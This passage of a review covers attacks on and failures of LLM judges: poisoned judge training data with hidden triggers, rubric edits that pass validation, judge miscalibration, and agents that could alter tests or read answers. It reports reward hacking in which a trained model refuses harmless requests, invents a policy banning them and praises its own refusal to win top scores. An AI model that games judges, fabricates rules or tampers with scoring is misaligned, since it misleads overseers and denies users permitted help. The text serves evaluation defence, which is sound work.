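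## Experiments that corrupt the judge's training, its rubric or its use as a training signal

Once an attacker has corrupted a judge's training or rubric, the judge will give wrong verdicts on answers that look ordinary, so the attacker doesn't have to manipulate each answer.

A developer can also get a misleading score unintentionally. If they train a model on a judge's scores for long enough, it may learn how to get high scores from that judge instead of how to answer well.

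### A trigger hidden in the judge's training data

Some evaluators make their own judge by training an open model on thousands of answers that already have scores. *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an attacker poisons part of that data. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a rare two-letter word, to some of the answers and makes sure they have the top score. The attacker also trains their own model to put the trigger in everything it writes. The judge then gives that model high scores, whatever the quality of its answers.

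The main experiment used a Mistral-7B judge that scored answers from 1 to 5. Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of its 100,000 training examples and then had it score the attacker's model, a version of Llama-3-8B, on 80 questions. They compared three levels of access:

| Access | Real-world example | What the attacker controls | Average score | Answers with the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Publishing text that others may collect for training | Text | 1.31 → 2.33 | 0% → 1% |
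| Partial | Working as an annotator | Text and scores | 1.35 → 2.96 | 0% → 25% |
| Full | Publishing a finished judge for others to download | Text, scores and choice of examples | 1.51 → 4.90 | 0% → 94% |

GPT-4o-mini, a judge outside the attacker's control, gave the same model an average of about 1.6, so the 4.90 was almost entirely false.

The results differ so much between access levels because the judge learns little about the trigger when an answer's quality already explains its score. This was the case with minimal access, where the attacker could add the trigger only to answers that already had the top score. With full access, the attacker chose answers that had scored below 5 and changed their scores to 5, so only the trigger could explain the new scores.

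The table covers the rare-word trigger, which was usually the strongest. Tong and colleagues also tried a biblical writing style and a particular sentence structure, which a reader would be less likely to notice. With minimal access, both slightly lowered the attacker's average score, so the evidence that someone could corrupt a judge just by publishing text on the web is weak. More access didn't always help the attacker. The biblical style earned the top score for 85% of answers with partial access but only 62.5% with full access.

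When the attacker had full access and poisoned 1% of the data, or about 1,000 examples, the judge gave the top score to 81% of the attacker's answers according to the main text, and 76% according to the appendix. But the appendix also shows that the judge's exact agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers fell from 45% to 22.5%, so someone who compared the two judges on ordinary answers might have noticed a problem.

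The attack was harder to hide in pairwise judging. With full access, the rare-word trigger raised the attacker's win rate from 22.5% to 95%, but the judge's accuracy on clean comparisons fell from 79% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The other two triggers lowered the win rate.

Tong and colleagues also planted the trigger in a competitor's model and taught the judge to give it the lowest score. With full access, the judge gave that score to 96% to 100% of the model's answers, but the model was so poor that 69% to 81% of its answers had the lowest score before the attack.

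Two other systems that work like judges were also vulnerable. In a small Llama model that filters toxic prompts, poisoning 10% of the training data raised the attack success rate from 45.0% to 82.9%, according to the results table. The rate after poisoning is given as 89% in the abstract and 83.9% in the case study. The 45.0% is surprisingly high for a filter that was right 92.7% of the time on clean prompts, so it may include harmless prompts that the filter correctly let through. If so, the rise of 38 percentage points is a better guide to the attack's effect than the final rate. In a model that ranks search results, poisoning 10% of the training data put the attacker's document first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, compared with 0.7% for the clean version.

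Filters did little to detect the triggers. A perplexity filter flagged at least 79% of the answers with a trigger, but also more than 80% of the clean answers.

### Merging two judges

The best defence in these experiments was model merging, which averages the parameters of two models trained from the same base:

θ<sub>merged</sub> = αθ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − α)θ<sub>B</sub>

As a defence, Tong and colleagues merged a pointwise judge with a pairwise judge, giving them equal weight (α = 0.5). Developers already merge such judges to get one model for both tasks, so the defence requires little extra work.

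For pointwise judging with full access, merging cut the share of top scores from 94% to 0% and lowered the average score from 4.90 to 1.62, close to its value before the attack. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45% to 54%. These improvements occurred even though both merged judges were poisoned. Tong and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the backdoor's effect on the parameters.

Merging was much less effective for pairwise judging. With full access, the attacker's win rate fell from 95% to 59%, still far above the 22.5% before the attack. With minimal access, the win rate rose from 31% to 46%. The abstract's claim that merging reduces attack success to nearly zero is therefore true only of pointwise judging.

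Further training on clean data also cut the share of top pointwise scores from 94% to 6%, but the average score remained inflated at 2.79. This training requires data that the evaluator can trust. Showing the judge five worked examples left the share of top scores at 75%.

None of these tests involved an attacker who expected the defence. An attacker who knew that the evaluator would merge judges might be able to train a backdoor that survives averaging. Merging also requires access to the judge's parameters, which customers of a commercial judging service usually don't have. They could still compare the service's scores with those of a judge from another company.

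### Rubric edits that pass validation

Editing a rubric takes much less access than poisoning a judge, and teams often edit rubrics to make them clearer. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies an editor who can change the rubric but not the judge or the answers. Before accepting an edit, the evaluator checks how often the judge agrees with human preferences on a benchmark. The evaluator then uses the new rubric in a target domain, where there are no labels to check it.

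Let *A*<sub>bench</sub>(*R*) be the judge's accuracy on the benchmark with rubric *R*, and *A*<sub>target</sub>(*R*) its accuracy in the target domain. An edited rubric *R*′ causes what Ding and colleagues call rubric-induced preference drift if

*A*<sub>bench</sub>(*R*′) ≥ *A*<sub>bench</sub>(*R*) − ε and *A*<sub>target</sub>(*R*′) < *A*<sub>target</sub>(*R*) − τ

Here ε is the small loss the evaluator tolerates on the benchmark, and τ is the least damage in the target domain that counts as drift.

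To find such rubrics, the software starts with a dozen versions of an ordinary rubric and tests each on samples from both domains. It discards versions that do clearly worse than the original on the benchmark and, of the rest, keeps the ten that do worst in the target domain. A language model then rewrites those ten using two sets of supposed mistakes. The benchmark set contains real mistakes by the judge, while the target set contains correct judgments that the software has marked as wrong. The rewriting model has no information about the false labels, so its task looks like ordinary improvement. After four rounds, the software picks the rubric that lowers accuracy most in the target domain without lowering it on a held-out part of the benchmark.

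The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-14B as the judge on 1,000 new comparisons from each domain. The last column comes from the same search without the target cases, which is close to what an honest editor might do.

| Benchmark and target domain | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy after honest search |
|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness; real-world questions | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 60.4% |
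| General helpfulness; creative writing | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 58.2% |
| Harmlessness; PKU-SafeRLHF to RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 85.0% |
| Harmlessness; Anthropic's data to PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 65.1% |

The largest falls were 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness. In the third row, the judge went from being right about 80% of the time to doing little better than chance, while its benchmark accuracy improved.

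The deliberate search caused most of the damage. The honest search did less damage in every row and even improved the result in the third. But in the last row, the honest search accounts for 4.7 of the 7.1 points lost, so someone sincerely trying to improve the rubric could do that much harm.

An attacker may not need a clever search either. Ding and colleagues had a language model write varied rubrics without feedback, then chose the most damaging one that passed validation. This lowered target accuracy by 2.1 to 4.7 points.

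The attacker's software used 2,000 labelled comparisons from the target domain, half to explore and half to choose the final rubric, while the evaluator in this scenario had none. This was a large advantage, and an attacker with fewer labels would probably do less damage.

The edited rubrics also affected judges that the software hadn't used in the search. In the third row's target domain, the same rubric lowered Gemma-3-27B's accuracy from 82% to 61% and DeepSeek-V3's from 73% to 54%.

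### Why validation on other data misses the problem

The edited rubrics looked sensible. One told the judge to favour direct answers and penalise context the user hadn't asked for. When a user asked what a startup founder might say at a party, human raters and the judge using the original rubric preferred a response with several options, but the judge using the edited rubric preferred a response with only one. An edited rubric for harmlessness treated saying as little as possible as a sign of safety.

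Ding and colleagues asked two language models and human reviewers to compare the edited rubrics with the originals, without telling them which was which. The models consistently preferred the edited versions, and people also favoured them. Independent reviewers who see only a rubric's text may therefore miss the problem, although the sample was small, with 30 evaluations per comparison.

A benchmark can miss the harm from a rubric edit because the edit affects accuracy only where it changes verdicts. If the edit corrects a share *c* of verdicts and spoils a share *s*, accuracy changes by *c* − *s*. Suppose a new line about brevity changes 10% of the verdicts on the benchmark, and half of those changes are corrections. Accuracy stays the same. In the target domain, the line might change 30% of verdicts, and only one in five of those changes might be a correction. Accuracy then falls by 24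 − 6 = 18 points. A benchmark ten times as large would measure the lack of change on the benchmark more precisely, but it would still miss the drop in the target domain.

A second benchmark helps if it contains the kind of case that the edit affects. Ding and colleagues tested this by keeping only rubrics that passed on two benchmarks. They also tried showing the judge correct examples and taking a majority vote of three judges. The table shows how many percentage points the edited rubric still lowered target accuracy with each method.

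| Target domain | No defence | Correct examples | Three judges | Two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The second benchmark roughly halved the loss on helpfulness but didn't reduce the loss on RMB, the worst case. This second benchmark also tested safety, and the judge's accuracy on it rose from 87% to 89% with the damaging rubric. These results may overstate how well the defence works, because Ding and colleagues chose from rubrics that the software had already found and didn't test an attacker who searches with both benchmarks in mind.

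The majority vote helped so little because all three judges followed the same rubric. Maloyan's committee of different models defended well against manipulated answers, but using different models offers much less protection when they all follow the same bad rubric.

### How a biased rubric changes a trained model

Developers also use judges to label training data. Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B choose the better answer in each of 20,000 pairs per domain, once with the original rubric and once with the edited one. They then trained models with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the chosen answers and less likely to produce the rejected ones.

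DeepSeek-V3 compared the resulting models. After training on target data, the model trained with the edited rubric's labels won 40% of comparisons on real-world questions and 42% on harmlessness. More surprisingly, training with the edited rubric's labels also led to losses on the benchmark domains, where the rubric had passed validation. After training on benchmark data alone, the model trained with those labels won 43% of comparisons on helpfulness and 34% on harmlessness.

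This can happen because accuracy measures how often the judge is wrong but not which kinds of answers its mistakes favour. For example, two rubrics could each lead to 30% wrong verdicts. A model would learn nothing about length from the first rubric's mistakes if they favoured short answers as often as long ones, but it would learn to be brief if the second rubric's mistakes all favoured short answers. In one of the published examples, a model trained with the edited rubric gave a single-token answer when the question called for a short explanation.

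DeepSeek-V3 had also rewritten the rubrics, so it wasn't a completely independent judge. But two reward models, which are trained to score answers, also rated the models trained with the original rubric higher. On the target domains, models trained with the rewritten rubrics won only around 40% of the time.

### Models that learn to satisfy a judge

No one has to tamper with a judge for training to exploit its weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple model of the problem:

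*J* = *r* + *B* + ε

A judge's score depends on the true quality of the answer, the combined effect of the judge's biases, and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score through these biases instead of by improving the answers. Retesting with the same judge removes lucky gains from noise, but not gains from bias.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge, whose scores they treated as correct. It scored about 164,000 examples from 0 to 9, and the researchers used the scored examples to train smaller Qwen3 judges. They then trained three other models to get high scores from the small judges, and checked the results with the reference judge.

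During training, a model writes eight answers to each prompt and the small judge scores them. The software converts each score *r*<sub>i</sub> into an advantage:

*Â*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean) / standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose seven answers score 5 and one scores 9 because it contains a phrase the judge overrates. That answer is about two and a half standard deviations above the average, so training strongly reinforces it, just as it would if the answer had scored 9 for being better.

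Some small judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Training against the judges that didn't reason led to ordinary reward hacking. Most of the trained models eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the small judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Neither a penalty for moving too far from the original model nor giving the judge detailed rubrics written by the reference judge prevented it.

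Validating the judges beforehand would not have predicted which ones would fail. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | What happened to the models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reference judge's scores fell |
| 4B, reasoning, not trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
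| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Reference judge's scores rose sharply |

The 14B judge had the highest agreement but led to reward hacking. The two 4B judges differed in agreement by less than a point but led to opposite results. A fixed set of answers can't include the strange ones that a model will produce during training.

### Answers that misled other judges

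Even the reference judge gave the trained models high scores in the last row of that table, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that a bad answer could earn such a score. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the trained Llama-3.1-8B refused and claimed that a platform policy banned such writing. It marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a policy that forbade exactly what the user had asked for. The reference judge accepted all this and gave the answer a 9.

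The model used the same strategy in all 100 examples that the researchers inspected. The strategy resembles the injections that people have written by hand to use against judges, but nobody wrote this one or told the model to cheat. The model's scores from the reference judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply, which suggests that it found the strategy by trial and error.

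The judge's prompt already included an instruction to treat adversarial answers as very poor. Liu and colleagues added rules aimed at this trick and changed the prompt's format and structure, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

They also tested the two Llama models, one trained against a pointwise judge and the other against a pairwise judge, on Arena-Hard-V2. In this benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The figures are win rates, statistically corrected for style.

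| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise training | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise training | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

An eight-billion-parameter model almost matched o3, one of the strongest models of 2025. Without the style correction, the Llama model with pairwise training beat o3 on both sets, winning 99% of its comparisons on one and 97% on the other. Its answers added requirements to the user's request and then met them. GPT-4.1, the judge, tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own and score the other answer lower for missing them.

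These results are strong evidence that a trick learned from one judge can work on another, because GPT-4.1 played no part in the training and judged in a different format from the pointwise judge. But the trick didn't emerge equally in every model, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard. Training also took a lot of computation, up to about 120 hours on 64 high-end processors, half of which ran the judge. All these judges are now old, and the same trick might not work on newer ones, though a model trained against a newer judge could find a different trick.

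### Checking rubric changes and using a separate judge

None of these studies tested version control for rubrics, but it would make the damage much easier to find. An evaluator who keeps every version of a rubric can run the old and new versions on the same answers from the target domain and find the verdicts that changed, without any human labels. In the RMB case, accuracy fell by 27.9 points, so at least that share of the verdicts must have changed. Reviewers who saw those cases would have been much more likely to notice the problem than reviewers who saw only the rubric.

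The evaluator needs labels from the target domain to find out whether accuracy has fallen. With 100 labelled comparisons, an accuracy of around 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is small enough to detect the collapse on RMB but not the 4.6-point loss on creative writing. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. Whoever edits the rubric shouldn't see these labels, because the attack depended on having such labels.

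For trained models, the obvious safeguard is to report scores from a judge that took no part in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes how to use such a judge as a warning system during training. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers. The software tracks the gap between their scores and how often the training judge accepts an answer that the stronger one rejects. If one judge is always half a point more generous, the gap stays constant, so a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge.

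The formula for *J* also shows the limit of this method. If the two judges have biases *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub>, then, ignoring noise, the gap between their scores is

(*r* + *B*<sub>1</sub>) − (*r* + *B*<sub>2</sub>) = *B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>2</sub>

If the judge used in training and the judge used to report results share a weakness, the reported results won't reveal it. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the reference judge exposed the models trained against judges that didn't reason, but it missed the invented policies. It had helped to train the small judge, so a shared weakness is unsurprising. Evaluators should therefore check how the training judge was made, as well as whether the reporting judge took part in training. Those checks wouldn't have been enough here, because GPT-4.1 had no such connection and was also misled.

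Using several reporting judges makes a shared weakness less likely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 only for evaluation and relies on their unanimous verdict for each criterion. Against human graders in medicine and science, each judge scored around 80 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Human graders agree with each other at a similar level. But the panel applies the same rubric as the training judge, so it can't detect a bad rubric.

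People should also read some of the answers. The Llama model refused harmless requests so consistently that anyone who read a few of its responses would have seen it. Rarer tricks take more reading. If one appears in 2% of answers, a reader needs a random sample of about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

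## Studies that check judges against human labels and known answers

A judge's agreement with human labels depends on two kinds of error. Suppose people label 500 answers good and 500 bad, and the judge passes 450 of the good ones and 100 of the bad ones. The 100 bad answers it passed are false positives and the 50 good answers it rejected are false negatives, so it agrees with people on 85% of the answers. Its sensitivity, the share of good answers it passes, is 0.9, and its specificity, the share of bad answers it rejects, is 0.8.

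Someone trying to cheat a judge can exploit its false positives, the bad answers it passes, and a high agreement rate can hide them. If 900 of the 1,000 answers were good, a judge that passed everything would agree with people 90% of the time, even though it rejected none of the bad answers (a specificity of zero). Even a specificity of 98% describes only the bad answers in the sample. If the few that passed all cited an invented source, anyone who noticed could cite one in every answer to get bad answers passed.

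A judge can also miss so many failures that it is useless for monitoring. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored transaction agents in real use and detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns. On one batch, it reported no failures.

A model judge can disagree with human graders because its grading scale is too coarse or because the work is hard to grade. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), an automated rule disagreed with human graders on 121 of 1,000 proofs, with 45 false positives and 76 false negatives. In 32 of the 45 false positives, the human had given a 4 or 5, but the judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. A judge that found a proof mostly right but incomplete had to choose 1 or 6, and 6 was a pass. When GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades, it agreed with the human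 on 22. The human wasn't necessarily wrong about the other 18, but many of these proofs were probably hard to grade.

### Safety judges on attacked models

Researchers who test a model's safety often try to make it produce harmful text and use a judge to count how often they succeed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that these judges work under conditions quite unlike those they were validated under. Attacks can produce garbled text, models differ in how they write, and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others.

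The study used 100 harmful requests, five attacks and four open models. People labelled 6,642 outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these themselves and hired people to label the rest. When the researchers checked 90 of the hired labels, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful.

They then tested four safety judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the text. On requests without an attack, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

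Making a judge stricter or more lenient didn't help. When a judge called JailJudge scored Llama's outputs, it gave a random harmful output a higher score than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. The scores of the two groups overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them.

These results are bad, but "coin flip" slightly exaggerates how bad. People labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Most attacks end in an obvious refusal, so this saved a lot of labelling work but also removed the easy cases. The four judges would probably have been right much more often on all the models' outputs. The study shows that they were poor at telling successful attacks from StrongREJECT's false alarms, but its results don't separate the effect of the changed conditions from the effect of choosing difficult cases.

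False alarms matter a great deal for attacks that make many attempts. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, and the usual scoring counts a success if the judge flags any output. Even if a judge wrongly flagged only one harmless output in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 independent attempts would be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 63%

In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged outputs that people also considered harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

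### A judge that falls behind the models

A judge can also become unreliable because the models it evaluates improve. Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad problems, came with a small judge called Omni-Judge, which compares a model's final answer with the reference answer. *Omni-MATH* (2024) validated Omni-Judge against GPT-4o's verdicts and found that both judges ranked the tested models in the same order.

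In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. They corrected the problems, removed those unsuited to a single exact answer, and had Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini grade five models on the remaining 4,181. Gemini 3 Pro moved up to first place when GPT-5 mini replaced Omni-Judge as the judge. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and another almost 4 points higher.

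The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or about 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and excluded those with faulty problems or reference answers. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mainly because it failed to recognise that two forms of an answer were equivalent. In one case it rejected a fraction that differed from the reference only in how far it was simplified.

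GPT-5's overall score was nevertheless almost the same under both judges, because the errors in each direction nearly cancelled out. Someone who compared only the two scores would have concluded that Omni-Judge worked well. The mathematicians checked only the answers on which the judges disagreed, so they couldn't find answers that both judges had graded wrongly.

### Six judges with similar errors

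*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on tool calls, where a program can check much of the work. Each of its 3,808 artificial tasks has a user's request, a list of 8 to 19 tools and a correct sequence of two to five calls. Every request comes in easy, medium and hard versions, and the harder versions are vaguer. Five models wrote sequences of tool calls, and six judges marked each sequence on its choice of tools, parameters, order and how much of the request it covered.

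The judges scored each of these 0, 0.5 or 1, once with the reference sequence and once without it, which produced 321,648 pairs of judgements. If a program gives the score *p* and the judge gives *m*, their agreement is 1 − |*p* − *m*|. Verma and colleagues report that on hard requests without a reference, all six judges reached only 77% to 82% agreement, regardless of size. That range is approximate, because agreement varied from 69.0% to 84.6% depending on which model's calls the judges were scoring.

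They attribute this ceiling mainly to the difficulty of the task. Their figures also allow a comparison with a hypothetical judge that gives everything full marks. For that judge, *m* is always 1 and agreement is *p*, so its result equals the average score of the model it marks.

| Model that wrote the calls | Agreement of the six judges | Agreement if every mark were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3–84.6% | 84.5% |
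| Qwen3-32B | 81.1–81.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4–81.2% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9–79.0% | 74.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 69.0–73.3% | 65.5% |

The judges did no better on Llama-3.3-70B's calls than if every call had been given full marks. They did somewhat better than that baseline on most of the other models' calls, but 80% agreement is much less impressive than it sounds. This was partly due to the instruction in the prompt for judges without a reference to start from full marks. When Verma and colleagues changed the starting mark to 0.5, average agreement rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B and by no more than 1 point for the three strongest models.

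Combining the judges didn't help either. On hard requests without a reference, all six together reached 79.5%, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5.4 alone. The judges tended to make the same errors, which averaging can't remove. They also gave identical marks 92.6% of the time without the reference and 79.1% with it, so their agreement came partly from the shared prompt.

The safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also tended to get the same outputs wrong. On outputs that all the other judges misjudged, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% and another's from 59% to 30%. A mixed committee like Maloyan's may still help against manipulation tailored to one judge, but an evaluator shouldn't treat a unanimous verdict as a substitute for human labels.

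### Judges that compare their own answers

A judge may also favour the model it is based on. This is hard to measure, because a strong model's own answer may simply be the better one. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

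Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers counted a choice only if the model picked the same answer both times. They measured self-preference as

β = ρ − ρ<sub>0</sub>

where ρ is how often the model firmly chose its own answer, and ρ<sub>0</sub> is how often it firmly chose a designated answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, the strongest preference in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went furthest in the other direction, with 19% against 42%. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed almost no bias.

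These figures don't show that models recognise their own writing. The baseline counts each pair of other models' answers in both orders, so ρ<sub>0</sub> is in effect half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. This corrects for the judge's inconsistency but not for its preference for certain kinds of answer. A judge that writes long answers and favours long answers would have a positive β even if it couldn't identify its own. The result for an evaluator is much the same, because that judge would still inflate its own score.

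Which answers were equal in quality is also uncertain. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the largest gap that counted as equal. But human experts agreed with about 80% of the classifications in a deliberately difficult sample, and the main findings held when the researchers changed the threshold for equal quality. The large biases are therefore probably real, but small ones are harder to trust. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference differently but has the same problem, because it also used models as the standard.

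Someone running an evaluation could exploit the bias by choosing a judge that favors the model they want to promote. Having the judge compare answers on five separate qualities and take a majority vote reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, so most of it remained. It is safer not to let a model judge itself or its competitors. Avoiding self-judging alone would not be enough, because a judge may also favor answers from a closely related model.

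### Correcting a score for known errors

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true pass rate. Let π be the true rate, *p* the rate the judge reports, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The judge passes some good answers and some bad ones, so

*p* = *Se* · π + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for judges:

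π = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

The judge from the start of this section had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and it passed 550 of 1,000 answers. The corrected rate is (0.55 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.50, which matches the true rate.

Now suppose that the developer of the evaluated model learns how to make bad answers look good to this judge, and specificity falls to 0.4. Half the answers are still good. The judge passes 450 good answers and 300 bad ones, so the reported rate rises to 0.75. An evaluator who still corrects the rate with the old specificity of 0.8 gets (0.75 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or about 0.79, as the estimated share of good answers.

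The correction has made the result worse because it treats the extra passes as evidence of more good answers, then divides by 0.7 to make up for the good answers the judge usually misses. A 20-point rise in the reported rate becomes a rise of almost 29 points in the corrected rate. More labels from the original validation set would only make the estimate of the old specificity more precise.

With the new specificity, the formula gives 0.50 again, but the estimate is less stable. The denominator is now 0.3, so an error of 3 points in the reported rate becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about small denominators and notes that reusing a calibration for another model assumes the judge's error rates stay the same.

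Researchers rely on this assumption in practice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's sensitivity at 0.871 and its specificity at 0.968 from 164 labelled pairs, then applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. Its confidence intervals account for sampling error in the 164 labelled pairs but not for a change in the judge's error rates, which the paper lists as a limitation. Assuming that the error rates stay the same may be reasonable when nobody is trying to fool the judge, but it is a poor assumption when the developer of the evaluated model can practise on the judge.

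### References, programs and repeated human checks

Reference answers can be wrong. In Ballon and colleagues' sample of 100 disputed verdicts, 11 involved a wrong or incomplete reference answer. One problem was to find all pairs of positive whole numbers with a certain property, and the reference listed four. GPT-5 gave a more general answer that included (9, 2), a valid pair missing from the reference. GPT-5 mini rejected the answer because its instructions were to treat the reference as correct.

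Judges also differ in how well they use a reference. Verma and colleagues found that, across all difficulties, references raised QwQ-32B's agreement with the program from 85.6% to 89.1% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9 points. In one case, a plan lacked the last of three required calls. Gemini gave it full marks for sequence when the prompt included the complete reference, and half marks when it didn't.

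Verma and colleagues then gave judges the reference from a different task. On hard requests, Gemini's agreement with the program was 78.9% with either the right or the wrong reference, and 84.6% with none. Simply having a reference probably changed how Gemini marked. They conclude that Gemini anchors on any reference it receives, but a judge that compared the calls with the wrong sequence would have rejected almost everything, and its agreement would have fallen sharply. The main results give a higher figure for Gemini with the right reference, 82.2%, so the identical figures for right and wrong references may be partly luck. Evaluators can test their own judge by swapping references in the same way before relying on references.

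MCP-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, shuffles the parts of the judge's rubric and averages the resulting scores. This helps if a judge gives too much weight to whatever comes first, and it makes text tuned to one exact prompt less likely to work. It doesn't help when an invented citation raises the judge's score regardless of the rubric's order.

Programs are better than judges when the evaluator can state exactly what must have happened. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) keeps checks of an agent's recorded actions separate from judges' opinions. Some agents claimed to have logged information without calling the tool for it, and a program can establish that from the record however convincing the final answer sounds. Experts write the tests and rules before the run, so one set of rules can serve many evaluations, but they can write rules only for tricks they have thought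 of. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose software the study uses.

Programs can also be too strict. In one of Verma and colleagues' examples, an agent swapped two calls that didn't depend on each other, and the program gave it only 0.33 for sequence. When people reviewed the program's scores on 120 hard tasks, they accepted 92.7% of all scores but only 82.5% of the parameter scores, often because the program had penalised extra details that the tool allowed. These rates probably overstate the program's accuracy, since the reviewers could see its scores and only one person reviewed each task. Even so, using the reviewers' corrections changed which judge came first.

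Repeated human spot checks are the most direct protection against the failure in the worked example, provided that people label answers from the run they are evaluating. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an estimator, PPI++, that suits this:

π̂ = *h* + λ(*p*<sub>run</sub> − *p*<sub>sample</sub>)

Here *h* is the share of a random sample that people pass, *p*<sub>sample</sub> is the share of the same sample that the judge passes, and *p*<sub>run</sub> is the judge's pass rate on the rest of the run. The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. In the manipulated run, people would pass about 50% of the sample, and the judge would pass about 75% of both the sample and the rest. The difference in brackets is then about zero, so the estimate stays near 50% even though the judge's pass rate is about 25 points too high. With 100 human labels, the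 margin of error is roughly 10 points.

A smaller check can still show that something is wrong. Before the manipulation, about 18% of the answers the judge passed were bad, so a person who read 50 of them would expect to find nine bad ones. Afterwards, 40% were bad, so the same person would expect to find 20. The evaluator should repeat the check for each new model, because a judge that was reliable on one model may not be reliable on the next.

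## Security audits of benchmark software

A model that can only write text can influence its score only through that text, but an agent with tools may have other ways to do so that don't depend on persuading a judge. If it can read files, it may find the reference answers. If it can write files or run commands, it may be able to change the tests, the scoring code or a program that the scoring code needs. If it can browse the web, it may find the answers online.

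An evaluator therefore has to stop the agent both from reading the answers and from writing anything that determines the score. The *RewardHackingAgents* experiments showed that preventing one does not prevent the other.

Some auditors only read the benchmark's code to look for ways to get a false score, while others also build an exploit to prove that this is possible.

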